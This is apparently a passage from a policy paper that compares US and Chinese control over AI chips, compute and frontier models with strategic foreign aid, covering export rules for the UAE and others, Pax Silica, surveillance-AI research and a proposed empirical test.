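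Diversion and political alignment are hard to separate completely, because helping to keep chips from China is itself a way of siding with the United States. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under its export rules. This is a form of conditionality in which governments must police evasion to avoid penalties. A friendly government can still fail to do so if it has a busy port and many Chinese customers, while a less friendly one may have no data centres to police.

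The two sets of rules have a lot in common, although the treatment of Singapore and the UAE looks like a reversal within four months. In the five countries, companies headquartered in the United States need no licence if the required reports on their chips are filed. The listed American companies need none in the UAE either. Most local private companies need a licence in all six countries. Microsoft can therefore get chips for a large data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can get its own. The UAE differs from the other five in that its government agencies and two of its companies can also get chips without a licence. A study that only counted the chips in each country would not show who controls them.

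### Pax Silica and the export programme

Washington also promotes AI exports through Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. India signed in February and the Philippines in April, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June.

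In the Pax Silica declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories promise little. They say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also say they want data centres free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", which is generally understood to mean China and those aligned with it. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia forecast in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* that members would benefit from advanced chips and some relief from export controls. The November rule shows that membership did not guarantee such relief.

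A separate statement on AI, signed by thirty-five countries, is closer to a policy concession. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. That would suit American AI companies, but a government that already disliked regulation gave up nothing by signing.

Some of the money attached to Pax Silica is literally foreign aid. The State Department offered up to $200 million to spread affordable smartphones running Android or iOS across the Indo-Pacific (Quesada, 2026, *State Department Launches Edge AI Package Developments*). It later sought up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up shipments of chips and minerals between partner countries, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. The Philippines has a more physical project, a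 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon. The two sums are far smaller than the price of a large AI data centre, and the announcements do not show that any member received chips for signing.

Signing Pax Silica is also weak evidence of a country's sympathies. Simanjuntak cites a 2026 survey in which 76.8% of respondents in the Philippines would choose the United States over China if forced to, while 66.3% of those in Singapore would choose China, yet both governments signed. Singapore trades heavily with China and has close military ties to the United States, and Simanjuntak sees its signature as an easy way to stay on good terms with both. Pax Silica membership is therefore a flawed measure of political alignment, in much the same way as UN votes.

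The American AI Exports Program starts with proposals from companies. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications for sale abroad, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). Approved groups get faster licence reviews and priority for federal credit, according to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. No signed sale to a foreign government under the programme appears to be public. If sales follow, cheap federal credit would be the part most like aid, because it would lower the buyer's cost as well as permitting the purchase.

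### Access to frontier models

A buyer keeps a chip after delivery, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer at once. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, and they returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. Simanjuntak writes that the US government restricted foreign access to the models, Fable and Mythos 5, without warning, citing national security.

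The restriction also applied to partner countries. India, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration four months earlier, asked the United States for reassurance that this would not happen again. European leaders cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American models. A donor that wanted to use model access as a reward would have exempted its partners, or at least warned them.

There seems to be no public case of a foreign government gaining or losing access to a frontier model because of its political alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but by arrangement with the companies. The tier rule would have set country-by-country rules for the weights (the files that contain what a model has learnt) of the most advanced closed models. BIS deleted the export category for these weights in November 2026. Companies also set their own restrictions. Anthropic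 has barred majority Chinese-owned firms since September 2025, wherever they operate.

### What China offers

Chinese chips have been scarce abroad. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Bloomberg reported the following month that Huawei had offered chips in the low thousands to potential buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The yearly share of Nvidia chips reported at the time for G42 alone was equal to half of Huawei's expected production. Huawei's output may have grown a good deal since.

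American pressure can also make Chinese chips less attractive, since a buyer that takes a few thousand chips from Huawei may put a much larger supply of American chips at risk. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of them, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explaining why.

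China has more experience with financing. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan, and moved government data there from servers abroad. The centre was built for storage and ordinary government computing, well before the current demand for AI compute. The lender in such a deal is usually a state bank, which can withhold money it has not yet paid out, but the building and its machines stay in the borrower's country.

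Some Chinese loans carry political terms. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and foreign governments. In every China Development Bank contract in the sample, breaking off diplomatic relations with China counted as a default, which would allow the bank to demand repayment. Many contracts also bound the borrower to secrecy. These loans funded all kinds of projects, so they do not establish the terms on which China finances AI data centres. But because such contracts can be secret, the lack of a published political condition is weak evidence that none exists.

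In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and said that China wanted to share its AI experience and products, particularly with the Global South. His proposal did not tie help to a country's votes or alliances, though a general invitation is weak evidence of who will later get the equipment. There is demand for such help. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that before an international dialogue on AI in 2026, governments were the only group of participants to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

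Open-weight models are the hardest of these offers to use as a reward because anyone can download and run them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many. The companies may gain users and China may gain goodwill, but neither can choose which governments benefit. A government that has downloaded a model could keep using it even after recognising Taiwan. It would still need chips to run the model, however, and China could stop its companies from releasing the next version.

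## Where the comparison with aid holds and where it fails

Aid donors and suppliers that license AI chips both control something foreign rulers want. But aid and chips differ in who pays for them, who can use them and how easily the provider can take them back, so only some of the findings on aid apply to chips.

| Feature | Strategic aid | Access to chips, compute and models |
|---|---|---|
| Gift or sale | Grant or cheap loan | Permission to buy at the market price |
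| Usual recipient | Poor states | States with money and electricity |
| Who profits in the supplying country | Some contractors, at taxpayers' expense | Chipmakers and cloud companies |
| Turning it into cash for a ruler's backers | Easy if the money enters the budget | Harder, through contracts and rented compute |
| Taking it back | The donor can stop future payments | Delivered chips stay, but new shipments, cloud services and hosted models can stop |

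### Permission to buy something scarce

An aid grant is worth its full amount to the government that receives it. A chip licence is worth only what the buyer gains from the purchase, which is

n × (v − p),

where n is the number of chips, v is what each one earns over its life and p is what it costs to buy and run. Suppose that a chip earns $60,000 and costs $50,000. A licence for 35,000 chips, G42's limit in November 2025, would be worth $350 million. The buyer would have to spend $1.75 billion to get that, and a grant of $1.75 billion would be worth five times as much.

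The value of a licence also depends on who else has one. If every country could buy freely, competition would push down the income from each chip, and a licence would be worth very little. A supplier that wants to use licences as rewards has to keep refusing some buyers, which conflicts with the Trump administration's aim of spreading American AI widely.

In the Emirati deal, money also goes to the supplier, because the UAE promised matching investments in American data centres. The closest thing to a gift is cheap federal credit. The US Export-Import Bank has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, and the White House wants to use it for AI exports, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. A $1 billion loan at two percentage points below the market rate would save the borrower about $20 million in the first year.

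Arms sales resemble chip exports more closely than aid does. In both kinds of sale, the buyer pays, a private company earns the money, and the supplier's government vets the customer. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the July 2026 rule for the UAE eased exports of chips and military equipment together. Access to chips also resembles private investment, which Alesina and Dollar found went to well-run economies more than to political friends. Data centres need capital, customers and cheap electricity, so many chips would go to the same countries even if politics played no part.

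The theory of policy concessions predicts that donors will buy concessions mainly from poor autocracies, where an extra dollar matters most. Aid would hardly interest a government as rich as the UAE's, but that government could not legally buy advanced chips without American permission. Washington can therefore use chips to bargain with rulers it could not have won over with aid. But a poor government gains little from permission to buy chips that it cannot afford or supply with electricity.

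A donor saves money by cutting aid, but a government that refuses a chip export licence costs its own companies revenue. A July 2026 analysis in Lawfare argues that US policy swings between strict and lax because the controls now hurt the companies the country relies on for its technological lead. The loss is smaller when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers. Senate Democrats complained that the Gulf deals would deprive American AI developers of chips they needed, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

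### What the supplier can take back

Like an aid donor that pays in instalments, Washington can withhold future chips, even though it cannot easily recall those already in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Suppose that a country installs the same number of chips every year and retires them after five years. If exports stop, it loses a fifth of its capacity after one year and three-fifths after three. It also falls behind sooner than those figures suggest because, as the Middle East Institute points out, advanced chips have only a short period of peak performance before better ones appear. A buyer that wants to keep up therefore needs a steady supply. Washington seems to be using this leverage, since later rounds of licences for the UAE will depend on how its investments go, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

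Hosted models are much easier to cut off, but the one big test showed that it can be hard to cut off only some users. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, including those on the company's staff. Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

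That kind of cut-off weakens conditionality. Dunning's argument was that a threat works only if the ruler believes it, but the ruler must also believe that doing as asked will keep the benefit safe. If p is the chance of losing access after refusing and q is the chance of losing it anyway, the ruler complies when

(p − q) × (A − B) > R,

where A is the value of access, B is the value of the best replacement and R is the cost of complying. Suppose access is worth $100 million, nothing can replace it and complying costs $60 million. A 90% threat works if q is zero, because the expected loss is $90 million. If the ruler sees a 40% chance of losing access even after complying, the loss he can avoid falls to $50 million and he refuses. India's request for reassurance after June suggests that at least one partner had started to worry about q.

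IFP, another Washington think tank, suggests easing such worries by offering foreign buyers data centres on their own territory and hardware that protects their data during processing. This could make American technology easier to sell, but it would also shift some control over that technology from Washington to the buyer's government.

### Whether access helps autocrats stay in power

AI access could help an autocrat by bringing in money, improving surveillance and administration, or showing that a powerful state stands behind him.

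The money is probably the least important of these in the Gulf. American technology companies are looking at moving some of their computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE want the business, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Renting out 35,000 chips at $3 an hour around the clock would bring in about $920 million a year before costs. That is little more than 1% of the roughly $77 billion a year that a state takes in by selling three million barrels of oil a day at $70 a barrel. American companies were also due to own four-fifths of the chips in the preliminary Emirati deal.

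A ruler could still reward backers with building contracts and jobs at state-linked firms. But Gulf rulers could already do this with oil money, so the extra rent is unlikely to determine whether they stay in power. The rent would matter more to a ruler without oil, who would also find it harder to pay for the chips.

There is better evidence on surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with contracts in which local police and other security agencies bought facial recognition technology. In a prefecture, a level of local government below the province, roughly 18 more incidents (one standard deviation) led to 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (about 0.20 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

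Places with more unrest may differ in other ways, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather conditions as an instrument for unrest. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 random starting points was 0.24. The true effect may therefore be nearer to the simpler estimate.

The technology also seems to have helped curb unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial-recognition AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

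*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. Compared with its sales of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. US sales showed no such pattern. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it imported Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points.

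Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. This counts against the idea that China mainly supplied the technology to states it was already supporting, although Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing subsidised the sales. The sales look more like arms sales than aid, because imports of both surveillance AI and Chinese weapons rose with unrest, while Chinese investment in infrastructure did not.

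Whether the imports kept autocrats in power is much less certain. Of the 21 countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly one time in five. Beraja and colleagues also found that imports during unrest were associated with worse elections, but they suggest that both may result from a regime's decision to tighten control.

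Both datasets end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and facial recognition needs far less compute than a frontier model. A police force could run it on a modest number of chips, so refusing an autocrat a giant data centre might do little to prevent this kind of surveillance. Large amounts of compute would matter more if a government used advanced models to read millions of messages and files, more than any police force has the staff to read.

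Visible support from a patron could help a ruler even if the chips earned no money, because members of a winning coalition have more reason to stay loyal if they expect the ruler to last. The July rule gave the UAE a status that no other Middle Eastern state has, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). American companies with expensive data centres in the country may also want Washington to protect its government. But the UAE already had close military ties with the United States, so it would be very hard to measure how much the chips add to that support.

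### What Washington should ask for in return

Critics of current policy mostly accept that the United States should export AI but disagree about what it should demand in return. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the programme to serve as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, similarly proposed spending public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not provide.

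A government owes Washington little for a sale that Nvidia would have made without help, so a good test of whether a benefit is a reward is whether it depended on Washington's help. The programme's formal benefits also go to American companies, including help from US officials abroad, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) explains. By July 2026 the programme had drawn 78 applications. Officials said this was more than they had expected, while former officials said it was far fewer than they had expected, according to the German think tank GPPi (2026).

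Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* lists concessions that Washington could demand from Gulf states, such as limiting their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies or replacing Chinese cloud services in government. It also shows how hard it is to tell whether a concession is real. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance before Microsoft invested in it, but control of those assets passed to another investment vehicle under the same Emirati national security adviser. Even after the much larger relaxation of July 2026, it was unclear what the United States had received in return, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

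The Trump administration's main reply is that blanket restrictions may push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, as KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, also favours exporting American compute, "just not to China".

The strength of the administration's argument depends on the product. It is fairly strong for models, because buyers can easily turn to cheap Chinese open-weight ones. According to Lawfare, these models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But that figure mostly reflects the choices of developers, many of whom may simply have wanted a lower price, so it does not show that refusing chips made governments switch sides.

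The argument was weak for chips in 2025, when Huawei could offer foreign buyers only a few thousand of them, but it may get stronger as Chinese production grows. CSET warns that time to build strong partnerships may therefore be running out, and Chatham House argues that any single point of control will eventually fail.

The UAE's record supports both sides. According to Langlois's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall*, the country moved closer to Beijing when the Biden administration pressured it. But G42 gave up Huawei equipment under American pressure when offered access to better technology. Pressure probably works better when the buyer can expect something valuable in return. It will also work better for specific requests than for a complete break with China, since Chinese companies already run data centres and telecom networks across the Gulf, as The Week's *How the Gulf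 has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) notes.

CSET sees the Gulf deals as a chance to build transparency, accountability and security rules into the data centres. It warns that without such rules and lasting leverage, the projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". It also worries that letting companies sell to China in exchange for a share of the sales will weaken that leverage. These rules must be enforced for as long as a data centre runs, so they depend on the buyer still wanting new chips or services. The United States could enforce some of them through American cloud companies, which can suspend a customer.

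Langlois wants Washington to refuse any deal that violates basic human-rights standards, and suggests that low-risk uses such as healthcare and urban planning could go ahead. But a data centre that serves hospitals can also serve the police, just as aid for schools can free up money for the army. Urban planning is not obviously low-risk either, since Beraja and colleagues treat "smart city" systems, which companies sell as tools for managing cities, as the main form of urban surveillance AI.

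Credibility is another problem for human-rights conditions. The Biden administration held up a $23 billion sale of F-35 fighter jets to the UAE and stopped selling offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia, but reversed both decisions, as Langlois acknowledges. A Gulf ruler could reasonably expect Washington to back down over chips too. A narrow condition that Washington would enforce, such as barring a particular police agency from a data centre, might achieve more than a broad one it would later drop.

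### A test modelled on the aid studies

Researchers could adapt Alesina and Dollar's equation to measure how much political alignment affects access:

ln(1 + licensed chips) = b × political alignment + income + electricity + demand for compute + US corporate presence + diversion risk + year effects + error.

Each control would have its own coefficient, and adding 1 keeps countries with no chips in the sample. If chips are allocated like aid, b should be positive. An effect close to the one for US aid, which increases by 78% for each standard deviation of voting similarity, would strongly support the comparison. If b fell to around zero after controlling for income, electricity and demand, chips would look like ordinary trade.

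The method that Beraja and colleagues used for surveillance AI could improve this test. A researcher could compare each country's imports of controlled chips with its imports of ordinary servers, which need no special permission. Friendly countries may buy more of both because they trade more with the United States. If political alignment predicted imports of controlled chips but not of ordinary servers, trade would be a much less likely explanation.

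The data would be hard to get, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. Even if BIS published its licence records, they would be misleading, because some Emirati buyers no longer need a licence. The number of licensed chips could fall while a country's access improved, so researchers would need to count delivered or installed chips instead.

There may also be too few buyers to detect an effect. With 30 countries and the five controls in a single year, political alignment would have to explain about 16% of the variation that the controls leave unexplained to be significant at the usual 5% level. One very large buyer could determine the result, so the UAE might need a separate term, as Egypt and Israel did in the aid study.

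Two of the controls would hide part of the effect. Controlling for diversion risk would remove the part of political alignment that consists of keeping chips from China. Controlling for American investment could also hide part of the effect, since companies may invest in a country because Washington has approved its chips. Researchers should run the equation with and without these two controls.

The measure of alignment could also mislead. Israel votes with the United States at the UN far more often than the UAE does, but it did not get the UAE's new status. In a test based only on UN votes, this would be evidence against political rewards, even though BIS cited the UAE's help in the war as a reason for the upgrade.

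Access can also change alignment, as it did when G42 dropped Huawei. Measuring each country's alignment before the 2022 chip controls would reduce this problem, but governments with older ties to Washington may also have more American companies and better export controls. A seat on the UN Security Council offers a cleaner comparison, because its timing has little to do with AI. Researchers could check whether chip approvals rise when a country joins and fall when it leaves, as US aid did. But only five new members join each year, and most buy few advanced chips. Bahrain, which joined in January 2026, is one of the few recent members likely to want many.
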